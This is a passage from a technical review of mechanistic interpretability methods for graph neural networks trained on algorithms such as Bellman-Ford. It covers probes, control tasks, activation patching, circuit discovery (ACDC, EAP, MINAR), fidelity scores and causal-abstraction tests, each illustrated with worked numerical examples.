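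*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examined trained language models that carry out intermediate steps as internal vectors instead of words. On a task that involved following links through a graph, two variants of GPT-2 largely ignored these vectors, while two others attended to them. A readable search pattern in the first two models' vectors would therefore be a poor explanation of their answers.

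### A distance probe that measures degree

A probe can also succeed by reading a different quantity from the one the researcher had in mind. Consider a tree of 16 nodes, in which a hub has five neighbours and each of these has two further neighbours, the leaves. The source is the hub. Suppose that a GNN has computed the degree of each node and nothing else. A probe trained to predict distance from the source will find the rule

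predicted distance = 2.5 − 0.5 × degree

which is correct for all 16 nodes.

| Nodes | Degree | Distance when the hub is the source | Probe's prediction | Distance when a leaf is the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Five middle nodes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 for one, 3 for four |
| Ten leaves | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 for the source, 2 for one, 4 for eight |

The probe has an R² of 1, but moving the source to a leaf reveals a problem that testing on more trees of this shape would not. The move changes most of the distances but none of the edges, so the degrees, the vectors and the probe's predictions stay the same, and R² falls to −1.44.

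This failure alone doesn't prove that the network lacks the distance. Degree and distance were interchangeable in the original trees, so a probe might rely on degree even if the vectors held both. Training a new probe on graphs with the source in many positions would address this. If the vectors hold only degree, no probe can succeed, because the same leaf with the same vector would need the answer 2 in one graph and 4 in another.

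Random graphs contain a weaker version of this correlation, since nodes with many edges tend to be closer to the source. Making the graphs sparser is a less clean test than moving the source, because it also makes distances longer. When Mirjanić and colleagues lowered the edge probability from 0.5 to 0.25 in tests of a Bellman-Ford network, the average distance rose from 0.15 to 1.1. Accuracy fell from 93% to 87% but recovered when they scaled down the edge weights, so the drop came from the larger distances rather than from sparsity itself.

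### Control tasks

Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's success does not depend on training. To find out how much comes from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also gave probes a control task with meaningless labels. The real task was to name each word's part of speech from the vectors of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

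A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective, with 31.4 points compared with 26.0 for the first.

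In a GNN, the probe is more likely to exploit a node's degree than a word's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem in language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning helped predict its label. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe could gain nothing beyond what position already revealed. A GNN researcher can use both controls with degree in place of position. In the 16-node tree, all nodes of equal degree are equally far from the hub, so shuffling distances among them changes nothing. The control probe therefore also scores 1, and the resulting selectivity of 0 reveals the problem without any new graphs.

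For a numerical property such as distance, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference in accuracy with the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

Control tasks assume that the vectors contain nothing that helps with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a probe that looked highly selective by another test reached 74.48% on a control task. Word vectors identify words, and GNN vectors often identify node degrees, so a high control score can come from the vectors as well as from the probe.

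### The geometry of a running algorithm

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to look for. Mirjanić and colleagues instead examined the overall shape of the states in a GNN trained on Bellman-Ford. They simplified the network so that its only nonlinear operation was the maximum over messages. For each round, they took the largest value of each of the 128 features across all nodes, giving one vector per graph. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

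Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation when the researchers counted each round as a separate point. If the variation were spread evenly over all 128 dimensions, three would account for 2.3%. Most of the movement was from one round to the next, so these directions largely track how far the computation has progressed. When the researchers treated the whole run on a graph as one point, the figure was 63.5%. From about the fifth round, the states moved very little as they settled toward a common region, but running the network for longer than necessary still reduced its accuracy.

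The researchers also changed the edge weights in ways that leave Bellman-Ford's choices intact. One way is to pick a number p(v) for each node and replace each weight w(u,v) with

w(u,v) + p(u) − p(v)

Along any path from the source to a node, the added numbers cancel except at the two ends, so every path to that node becomes longer or shorter by the same amount and the algorithm still selects the same one. The network's states for graphs related in this way formed clearly separate clusters. This is consistent with the network grouping inputs by how the algorithm runs on them, but the graphs in a cluster also had the same edges. A stronger test would use graphs with different edges that lead the algorithm to the same choices.

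Within each cluster, the states varied mainly along one direction. Adding noise along that direction lowered accuracy from 93.58% to 88.55%, whereas noise in a random direction lowered it only to 93.17%. Removing the direction entirely lowered accuracy to 63.46%. As a control, the researchers removed the average direction over all clusters, which lowered accuracy to 5.20%. The network depends on the average direction, but the experiment doesn't show what that direction represents.

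Reading the outputs at every round showed that only about 1% of nodes never received the right answer. Nearly all the final errors were at nodes where the network had been right in an earlier round and then switched, typically between two paths of similar length. Bellman-Ford never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Mirjanić and colleagues suspected that the cause was taking the maximum over messages, which passes a training signal only through the largest one. Replacing the maximum with a smoother version improved a stronger network, but only on 15 of the 30 CLRS algorithms.

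### Where probes help

Probes are most conclusive when they rule something out. Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara (2026), in *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, tested ten networks on pairs of graphs that ordinary message passing provably cannot tell apart, such as one long cycle and several short ones. With both trained and untrained weights, every network gave the two graphs in a pair the same vector, up to rounding error. No probe or later layer of any size can recover the number of separate pieces from such vectors. Therefore, none of these networks can count the pieces unless its inputs contain extra information.

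A failed linear probe is weaker evidence, because the property may be present in a nonlinear form or the fit may have gone wrong. GIN's R² of −139.4 for molecular shape means the probe made enormous errors on new molecules, but it is little evidence of what the vectors contain. Before rejecting the hypothesis that a network tracks Bellman-Ford's distances, a researcher should also try larger probes, more data and graphs with the source in different places.

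Probes also narrow down where to look next. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) uses one to measure what a graph encoder's output contains before a language model processes it. In the molecular networks of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, substructures were easiest to read after the first round and became harder to read toward the output. To test whether the network uses them, a researcher could sensibly start by altering the vectors after the first round and checking whether the answer changes.

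## How is a component shown to cause the output?

To test whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can read, researchers change an internal value while the network runs and measure the effect on its output.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component or fixes its value. Let M be a number calculated from the network's output, such as its error or the distance it reports for one node. The effect of ablating a component S on an input x is

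effect = M( x, with S held at a fixed value ) − M( x )

The fixed value is often zero or the component's average over a dataset. Activation patching takes the replacement from a second input instead, and needs three runs. The first is an ordinary run on the clean input. The second uses a corrupted input, which lacks the information under study. The third repeats the clean run but overwrites one value with its counterpart from the corrupted run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the importance of one connection e as

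| M( x_clean, do(e = e_corrupted) ) − M( x_clean ) |

where "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes.

In the four-node example, node a receives three messages in the second round: 4 from s, 3 from b and 1,003 from c. It takes the smallest, so its distance becomes 3. Suppose the corrupted graph differs only in the weight of edge s–b, which is 10 instead of 1. Then b's distance after the first round is 10, and its second-round message to a is 12. Patching this message into the clean run makes 4 the smallest value at a, so a's distance rises from 3 to 4. The message from b therefore affects the answer, and the increase of 1 is the distance saved by going through b.

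Researchers can also patch a clean value into the corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes patching a corrupted value into the clean run as a test of necessity, and the reverse as a test of sufficiency. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If two equally short routes each deliver a message of 3 to a node, replacing one message with 1,000 doesn't change the answer, so neither message is necessary. But if both messages are 1,000 in the corrupted run, restoring either one brings back the 3, so each is sufficient.

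### Estimating every effect at once

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates patching. ACDC works backward from the output and patches each connection in turn. If patching a connection changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes that connection. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections for a task in which the model had to follow one year with a later one, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

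ACDC needs a separate run for every connection it tests. The Bellman-Ford network of He and colleagues has 18,240 connections and their test set has 300 graphs, so testing every connection on every graph would take about 5.5 million patched runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate:

change in M ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) × ∂M/∂e

The derivative ∂M/∂e is the rate at which M changes when e changes slightly in the clean run. One forward pass on the clean input gives e_clean for every connection, and another on the corrupted input gives every e_corrupted. One backward pass gives all the derivatives, because the chain rule gives each layer's derivatives from those of the next layer. Scoring every connection therefore takes three passes per pair of graphs, or 900 passes for 300 pairs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the version that scores connections and keeps those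 with the largest scores.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. This assumption fails for a minimum. The table shows three ways of patching a message to node a in the second round, with a's distance as M.

| Change in the corrupted graph | Message patched | Clean value | Corrupted value | True change at a | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
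| s–b has weight 10 | b to a | 3 | 12 | +1 | +9 |
| s–b has weight 0 | b to a | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| s–a has weight 1 | s to a | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

In the first row, the estimate doesn't account for the message from s becoming the smallest once the message from b exceeds 4. In the third, the message from s is not the smallest in the clean run, so its derivative is 0 and the estimated effect is also 0, even though the true effect is not. Networks that use minimum or maximum aggregation have this problem in every round.

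Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in a small transformer that completes code documentation. The two were only weakly correlated (R² = 0.27), and the true effects were on average about half the size of the estimates. Even so, EAP recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A rough ranking can be enough to find candidates, and Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains.

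The estimate also fails if M measures how far the patched output is from the clean output. On the clean run this difference is 0, its lowest possible value, so every derivative is 0. To avoid this, He and colleagues use the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, which is usually not at its minimum.

EAP-IG refines EAP with integrated gradients, averaging the derivative over m inputs spaced evenly between the corrupted input and the clean one. In the first row of the table, the derivative is 1 for inputs that give s–b a weight below 2 and 0 for the rest. With m = 20, which He and colleagues use, 3 of the 20 inputs have a derivative of 1, so the average is 0.15 and the estimate falls from 9 to 1.35. EAP-IG takes about m times as long as EAP.

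### How MINAR applies this to GNNs

He et al. call their method MINAR (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning). The corrupted graph keeps the nodes and edges of the clean graph and changes only the features, so each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. For shortest paths, the researchers set every edge weight to 0 and reversed the starting values, giving the source 1,000 and every other node 0.

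MINAR averages each connection's scores over the nodes, then over the graphs, and takes the absolute value at the end:

score(i, j) = | average over graphs and nodes v of ( z′ᵢ(v) − zᵢ(v) ) × ∂L/∂ψⱼ |

Here zᵢ(v) and z′ᵢ(v) are the activations of neuron i at node v in the clean and corrupted runs, ψⱼ is the neuron that receives the connection, and L is the difference between the two runs' outputs. The formula, as He and colleagues print it, suits transformers, in which one component's output is added directly to the next one's input. But a change in neuron i is multiplied by the connection's weight before it reaches neuron j, so the linear estimate should include that weight. Without it, a connection of weight 0 between two active neurons could receive a high score.

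Keeping only the highest-scoring connections can produce a circuit with no path from input to output. Suppose an input feeds two neurons, p and q, and both feed the output. The scores are 5 for input→p, 1 for p→output, 2 for input→q and 4 for q→output. The two highest-scoring connections, input→p and q→output, do not meet. MINAR instead takes the highest-scoring connection and adds the whole input-to-output path through it that has the highest total score. Here that path is input→p→output. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, and stops after K such steps.

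Finding the longest path is slow in a general graph but fast in one without loops, where the time grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. The resulting circuit is always connected and can run on its own. But some connections, such as p→output with its score of 1, are included only because they complete a path. K is therefore smaller than the number of connections in the circuit. In the example, K = 2 selects all four.

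### Sufficiency, necessity and fidelity

The scores only identify a candidate circuit. Researchers test whether it is sufficient by running it alone, and whether it is necessary by running the network without it.

On its own, MINAR's 10-connection circuit for shortest paths had a test loss of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network and about 21,871 for the network without the circuit. The network clearly fails without the circuit, but the size of its loss means little because the loss function sums |1 − true distance / predicted distance| over nodes, and predictions close to 0 can make that sum enormous. For example, a single node with a true distance of 50 and a predicted distance of 0.01 would add 4,999.

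In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. They measure sufficiency as the circuit's performance divided by the full network's. This ratio can hide disagreements between the two when the network makes mistakes. If the network gives wrong yes-or-no answers at nodes 9 and 10 of a ten-node graph, and the circuit gives wrong answers at nodes 1 and 2, both are 80% accurate and the circuit's sufficiency is 1. But they disagree at four nodes, so the circuit is not faithful.

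For a larger network trained on seven tasks, He and colleagues use two fidelity scores that compare answers with the network's own:

Fid⁺ = share of nodes whose answer changes when the circuit is absent

Fid⁻ = share of nodes whose answer changes when only the circuit is present

A good circuit has a high Fid⁺ (it is necessary) and a low Fid⁻ (it is sufficient). The characterization score combines them as the harmonic mean of Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻:

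characterization = 2 × Fid⁺ × (1 − Fid⁻) / ( Fid⁺ + 1 − Fid⁻ )

The formulas printed in the MINAR paper do not match these definitions. They define each fidelity score as 1 minus the share of nodes at which the two answers differ, which is the share at which they agree. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues state that a higher Fid⁺ means a more necessary circuit and a lower Fid⁻ a more sufficient one. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, likewise describe Fid⁻ as a measure of how much the prediction changes. The "not equal" signs are therefore almost certainly a misprint for equals signs. In a ten-node example, the misprint would reverse the ranking of a good circuit and a poor one:

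| | Good circuit | Poor circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed without the circuit | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Answers changed with only the circuit | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Characterization, as described | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Characterization, as printed | 0.13 | 0.85 |

Even with the signs corrected, Fid⁺ can understate how necessary a circuit is when most nodes have the same answer. He et al. trained another network on both shortest paths and reachability. The intact network classified every node's reachability correctly. Without its circuit, it called every node reachable, which was still correct for 82% of them, so only 18% of its answers changed. The circuit alone was 98% accurate, so its characterization score on reachability would be only about 0.30, even though removing it left the network giving every node the same answer.

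The fidelity scores also don't penalize irrelevant connections. If a perfect circuit of 10 connections gained 500 irrelevant ones, both scores would stay the same. Similarly, Azzolin and colleagues found that several popular scores for explanations that select part of the input graph do not depend on the number of irrelevant elements. Their strict definition of necessity requires every change to the explanation to change the output. Applied to circuits, this definition would rule out the enlarged circuit, because deleting one of its connections at random would leave the output unchanged in 500 of 510 cases.

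### What to put in a component's place

Zero is a poor substitute for a missing message in a shortest-path network, because it is the smallest possible distance and is always selected as the minimum. If 0 replaces the message from b to a in the example, a's distance drops from 3 to 0, as if there were a route of length 0 through b. Replacing the message with 1,000 raises the distance to 4, the correct answer without that route. So does replacing it with 129.25, the average of all eight messages in that round. The seven-task network takes a maximum over messages that are never negative, so a message of 0 there can never displace a larger one.

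Conmy and colleagues found that circuit-finding methods were very sensitive to the choice of replacement values. They tested one such method, ACDC, on two small transformers compiled to run known algorithms, so the true circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when the replacement values were zeros, but performed poorly when they came from corrupted inputs. The researchers still preferred values from other inputs in general, because more interpretability projects had used them. They also cited other researchers' argument that zeros and averages take a network too far from the states it can reach.

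A corrupted input can be just as unnatural. No run of Bellman-Ford starts with 1,000 at the source and 0 everywhere else. Given that input, with all edge weights also set to 0, the hand-built network returns 0 for every node. The source's correct distance is also 0, so its output is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. With squared error as L, plain EAP then scores a connection's contribution to the source's correct output as zero. This corruption also changes both the starting values and the edge weights, so it can't distinguish the connections that handle starting values from those that handle weights. Moving the source to another node, or redrawing only the weights, would give a valid input and a more specific test.

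Keeping the graph fixed causes a different problem for tasks that depend only on its structure. Two of the seven tasks are to find the nodes and the edges whose removal would disconnect the graph. For these tasks, He and colleagues removed only the node positions, the numbers that label the nodes in order. The correct answers do not depend on these numbers, so the scores mostly identify connections that carry positions and may miss those used to recognise a critical edge. Adding an edge that creates a detour would change the correct answer, and He and colleagues suggest considering such changes. However, messages along a new edge have no counterpart in the clean run, so a researcher would have to choose a value for them.

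Azzolin and colleagues showed that similar choices matter when testing explanations of the input graph. Some tests set the features of supposedly irrelevant nodes to zero, while others delete edges, and different tests can rank the same explanation methods differently. A fidelity score therefore has little meaning unless researchers state what they removed and what they replaced it with.

Because MINAR takes the absolute value last, opposite effects can cancel across graphs as well as across nodes. The first two rows of the earlier table have true effects of +1 and −1, which average to 0, so the message from b to a would score 0 even though it mattered both times. He and colleagues mention that a sum could replace the mean, but opposite effects would cancel in a sum too. Taking absolute values first would prevent this, but random errors would then add up instead of cancelling.

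### Comparing a circuit with simpler alternatives

The simplest alternative to patching is to rank connections by the size of their weights. When He and colleagues tried this on the Bellman-Ford network, they found the same 10-connection circuit as with EAP and EAP-IG. Training had penalised large weights, so most unnecessary connections had already shrunk, and the patching scores added little. These small weights also make the sufficiency test less demanding, because deleting connections with weights close to 0 hardly changes the network.

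In the seven-task network, where training left more connections, the patching scores beat plain weights on most tasks. Weights are also limited because they give every task the same circuit. No scoring method was best in both networks. Another simple score, the derivative of L with respect to each weight, often did better than both EAP and EAP-IG in the seven-task network, but on the Bellman-Ford network it was the only method to miss the smallest circuit. Its circuit had 12 connections instead of 10.

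Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size. He and colleagues' comparison of four scoring methods does not include this control. In the Bellman-Ford network, a simple version of it would be too easy to beat. Ten connections drawn at random from 18,240 would include none of the circuit's connections about 99.5% of the time, so removing them would rarely do any harm. If only those ten were kept, they would almost never connect an input to the output. A fairer control would draw random input-to-output paths until they contained as many connections as the circuit. In the denser seven-task network, where circuits have hundreds of connections, this control would show how much of a circuit's fidelity comes from its size alone.

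Another control is to run the same search on a network that cannot do the task. Conmy and colleagues reset the weights of a trained transformer and searched it for a circuit that reproduced its output. All the methods they tested reproduced the trained network's output much better than the reset network's. But two methods that rank or select components, rather than removing them step by step as ACDC does, also had some success on the reset network, especially when the replacement values were zeros. They took this as a sign that these two methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

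The test must also run exactly the connections that the search selected. Many studies of language models keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The stricter test, which He and colleagues use, keeps only the selected connections. Repeating the search also helps, because repeated searches in the language models returned different circuits that worked equally well on the same kind of input. Keeping the connections that appear in most searches gives a more stable circuit, but a connection missing from it may still belong to another working circuit.

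## How is a component shown to carry out a particular algorithm?

Tests of sufficiency and necessity locate the circuit a network uses, but they don't identify the algorithm it carries out. The 10-connection circuit in He and colleagues' shortest-path network passes both tests, but it would also pass them if it followed a cruder rule than Bellman-Ford that gave nearly the same distances on the test graphs. To distinguish the two rules, a researcher has to state what the circuit is supposed to compute and test predictions that would fail if it computed something else.

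### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, proposed a three-step method. First, the researcher writes the suspected algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Second, the researcher proposes an alignment, a guess about which part of the network holds each variable. Third, the researcher performs an interchange intervention, which means running the network on a base input, overwriting one aligned part with the value it takes on a source input, and comparing the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

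Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose it first adds x and y, and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the first sum is 3 and the answer is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), the first sum is 9. Putting that 9 into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. If the chosen location held the total of all three numbers, the network would output the source total, 15.

Ordinary patching measures how much the output changes. An interchange intervention tests whether the new output matches the one predicted from the algorithm, so a component that strongly affects the output can still fail. If the predictions hold for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct when someone intervenes.

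### A shortest-path example

In one example graph, edges of weight 2 and 4 join the source s to nodes a and b. An edge of weight 3 joins a to v, and an edge of weight 2 joins b to v. After one round of Bellman-Ford, the distance stored at a is 2, the distance at b is 4, and v still has its initial value of 1,000. In the second round, the candidate distances for v are 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 2 = 6, and the algorithm keeps the smaller, 5.

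For the source run, the researcher changes the weight of s–a to 6, so a holds 6 after the first round. Copying a's state from this run into the base run changes the offers to 9 and 6, so v should now hold 6 if the network follows Bellman-Ford.

The table compares this prediction with those of three other rules. Hop counting multiplies the number of edges on the route by 2.5, a typical edge weight. Averaging takes the mean of the two offers. The greedy rule goes through whichever neighbour is closer to the source, without considering the last edge.

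| Rule | No swap | a's state from a run where a holds 6 | b's state from a run where b holds 7 | a's state from a run where a holds 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Hop counting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Averaging | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.25 |
| Greedy | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |

Without a swap, three of the rules give 5 and averaging comes within 10% of it. Hop counting and averaging fail when a state where a holds 6 is swapped in, but the greedy rule still passes. Only the last column distinguishes the greedy rule from Bellman-Ford, because in that case a is closer to the source but the route through b is shorter.

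The result also depends on when the researcher reads v. The base graph still has an edge of weight 2 from s to a, so under Bellman-Ford a returns to 2 in the second round and v returns to 5 in the third. After three rounds, Bellman-Ford and hop counting therefore make the same prediction. The researcher has to run the algorithm with the same swap and for the same number of rounds as the network, and read v before it returns to 5.

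### Scoring the swaps

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When the outputs are distances, the researcher also has to choose how large a difference to tolerate. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* and point out that the score reduces to ordinary accuracy when the base and source are the same input.

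In a graph, many swaps between different inputs are almost as uninformative. If v has twenty neighbours, replacing the state of one of them usually leaves the minimum unchanged. If the algorithm predicts no change for 90% of swaps, a location with no effect on the output would score 90% in an otherwise accurate network. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only from swaps that should change the answer. Swaps that should change nothing are still worth reporting separately, since one such swap in the table rules out averaging.

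Those experiments used language models that judged how two sentences were logically related. A model based on BERT was right on 88.5% of a difficult test set, and a simpler LSTM model on 46.3%. For each variable of a tree-shaped logical algorithm, the researchers ran swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group in which every swap succeeded. The groups were sizeable for BERT and much smaller for the LSTM, so the algorithm described BERT on part of the data. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps of that relation worked at only a few.

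### Choosing the variables

Two descriptions of a circuit can agree on every ordinary run but predict different outputs when an internal value is swapped in from another run. For example, He and colleagues' network without self-loops approximates a minimum by combining a neighbour's candidate distance, x_nbr, with a correction, ReLU( x_nbr − x_self ), where x_self is the node's current distance. The correction could be an amount to subtract from the candidate, or a yes-or-no variable that records whether the node's own value is smaller. It is 4 for a candidate of 7 and a current distance of 3, and 6 for a candidate of 10 and a current distance of 4. Swapping the 6 into the first case gives 7 − 6 = 1. If the correction were a yes-or-no variable, the result would still be 3, because the node's own value is smaller in both cases. The circuit therefore subtracts an amount rather than selecting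 one of the two numbers.

It is easy to miss this difference. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues use a similar circuit for a maximum as an example of abstraction:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ [ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ]

The reduced model replaces the first two terms with one variable that records which input is larger. It is accurate on ordinary runs, but it fails when the values of those terms are taken from another run. For the inputs 3 and 7, using the first two terms from a run on 4 and 10 gives ½(0 + 6 + 10) = 8. The reduced model still predicts 7, because the second input is larger in both runs.

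A researcher can also choose a coarser description. The same paper writes bubble sort as a causal model with infinitely many variables, most of them blank for any given list, so that it covers lists of every length. It then merges the intermediate steps until only the sorted list remains. A similar model of Bellman-Ford could cover graphs of every size, but if it kept only the final distances, it would not distinguish the parallel version from the sequential one. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The claim that a network implements Bellman-Ford is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which intermediate values must match.

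### When several explanations pass

Even once the level of detail is settled, more than one explanation may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed the XOR of two bits. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. When the researchers interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and found that 159 ways of aligning them with the network passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

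The same neuron can be interpreted as computing different logical functions. Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs, and its activation is 0.1 when both are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If activations above 0.3 count as 1 and the rest as 0, the neuron computes OR, but if the cut-off is 0.7, it computes AND. Later neurons may be compatible with either cut-off.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

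These were fully connected networks with two input bits, so the counts do not transfer to GNNs. Breadth-first search keeps only one bit per node, so it probably leaves similar room for reinterpretation. Bellman-Ford probably leaves less, because a proposed distance variable has to match many different numbers at every node.

Extracted circuits can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token (a word or part of a word) from earlier in a text. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that internal states from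 common and rare tokens could replace each other.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that copying and recall used different components, the tests found two distinct computations.

The claim that a GNN learned Bellman-Ford is in doubt if a different algorithm also fits the same circuit, but not if two circuits both run Bellman-Ford. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that this ambiguity doesn't matter, because an explanation may only need to predict and control the network's behaviour. That is reasonable for inputs like those already tested. But in Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's experiments, a rule that depended on degree matched breadth-first search on every training graph and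 then failed on graphs of another shape. An explanation can reliably predict such failures only if it identifies which of the two rules the network follows.

### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

So far, each variable has had its own neurons. If a network spreads a variable over many neurons, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the network's state into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it until the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. The original version allowed only rotations and similar linear maps.

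Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under a few conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The test then can't show which algorithm the network uses. The most important condition is that every layer gives each input a different state, which lets the map act as a lookup table. The map identifies the input from the state, calculates the algorithm's variable and puts it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, it looks up a state from which the rest of the network will produce the predicted answer. The proof also assumes that every layer has such a state for each possible answer.

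Their experiments confirmed that computers can learn such maps. In one task, a language model read a sentence about two people and predicted which of them received an object. With a flexible enough map, models with random, untrained weights scored 100% on the swaps, even though they could not do the task. With linear maps, scores followed the largest model's ability much more closely as it trained.

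A GNN with minimum aggregation may not satisfy the condition about distinct states. Node v holds 5 whether b sends 6 or 60, and other nodes may not preserve the difference. Failing the condition offers little protection, however, because a flexible map could still match a false algorithm on most swaps.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. Suppose each node's vector contains a distance d, which the network uses, and a degree g, which it never uses. A researcher applies a reversible linear map to get the coordinates g and r = d − g/2. For a node with distance 6 and degree 2, r is 5. Swapping in a degree of 6 while keeping r fixed changes the distance to r + g/2 = 5 + 3 = 8. Every such swap supports the claim that two extra edges add 1 to the distance, but only because of how the researcher defined r.

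*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and shows that it occurs in language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. One case is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where an existing benchmark had proposed that the model might store whether to carry a one. Rotations alone could not locate this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates produced swaps that changed the tens digit as predicted.

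Removing those two directions from the model only lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The directions could control the answer, but the model barely relied on them for addition. Since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, Sutter and colleagues also moved the state to many points in the plane of the two directions and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. One direction could do both for a feature they considered genuine, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In the degree example, a simpler check is enough, because overwriting g without using the map leaves every distance unchanged.

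### Ruling out false matches

One defence is to restrict the map for a reason independent of the test score. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect the network to store the variable linearly, but give no general rule for other cases. GNN researchers have a stronger reason to restrict the map when the network uses minimum aggregation, which works properly only on a distance that one neuron carries alone. They can therefore require the map to select single neurons for messages that enter the aggregation, but this reason does not apply inside the message and update functions. The map should also be the same at every node, since all nodes share the same weights.

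Researchers can also list the rival algorithms in advance and choose swaps for which those algorithms predict different results, like the state with a at 3.5 in the table. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It repeatedly runs an intervention for which at least two remaining candidates predict different results, then discards those that were wrong. It stops when the remaining candidates predict the same result for every allowed intervention. If the true description was on the original list, these predictions are all correct, including those for interventions that were not run.

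The procedure was tested on image classifiers. In the training images, the colour of each digit varied with its size, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of edits to a single digit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network perceived.

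The guarantee depends on which candidate algorithms are on the list. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so certificates covering interventions on that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. The same risk would arise for a GNN if the list included Bellman-Ford, hop counting and averaging but not the greedy rule.

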